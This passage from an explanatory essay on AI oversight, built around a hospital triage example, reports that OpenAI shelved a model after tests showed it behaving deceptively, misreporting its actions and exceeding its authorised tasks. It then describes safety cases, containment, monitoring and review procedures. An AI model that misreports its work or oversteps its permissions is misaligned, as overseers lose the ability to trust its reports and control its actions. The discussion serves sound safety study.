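Abel's agent and Alice's robot are uncertain because their designers built uncertainty into the calculation, but a trained language model that asks questions may only have learned that people like to be asked. The Google DeepMind model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" habitually asked questions without a good reason to be unsure. Before relying on such a model to ask at the right moments, the hospital would need to know something about why it asks. Or the hospital could enforce the rule itself by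 sending every patient who arrives unconscious or alone to a doctor, whatever the assistant recommends.

### How developers decide

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

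The reported reasons for holding the model back concern its conduct. OpenAI didn't need to know whether the model overstepped because it was eager to finish or because it had some other aim, since either was a reason to hold it back. Deciding to release a model is harder, because a model with a bad motive can still behave well in tests.

A *safety case* is one way to organise the evidence for release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make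 AI models hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes how these guidelines would work. The documentation must cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers must look for the cause in the training itself, for example by removing parts of it to see whether the behaviour changes. That would address the question METR's investigation had to leave out. OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and was still putting them into practice when it published them.

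OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm. Alignment and other controls become more important as the model gains wider access.

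On 1 December, an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reported that OpenAI wanted all leading developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding agreed levels of capability. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal did not include criteria for passing it.

The hospital could write a safety case for night-time triage that does not depend on the assistant's motive. The assistant would only order the queue, and a nurse would check each waiting patient every 15 minutes, so even an assistant that was trying to avoid complaints could not leave a dying patient unseen for longer than that. The argument is sound for patients who can safely wait 15 minutes, but for those who can't, the hospital would have to have the nurse check more often or show that the assistant will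 put them first.
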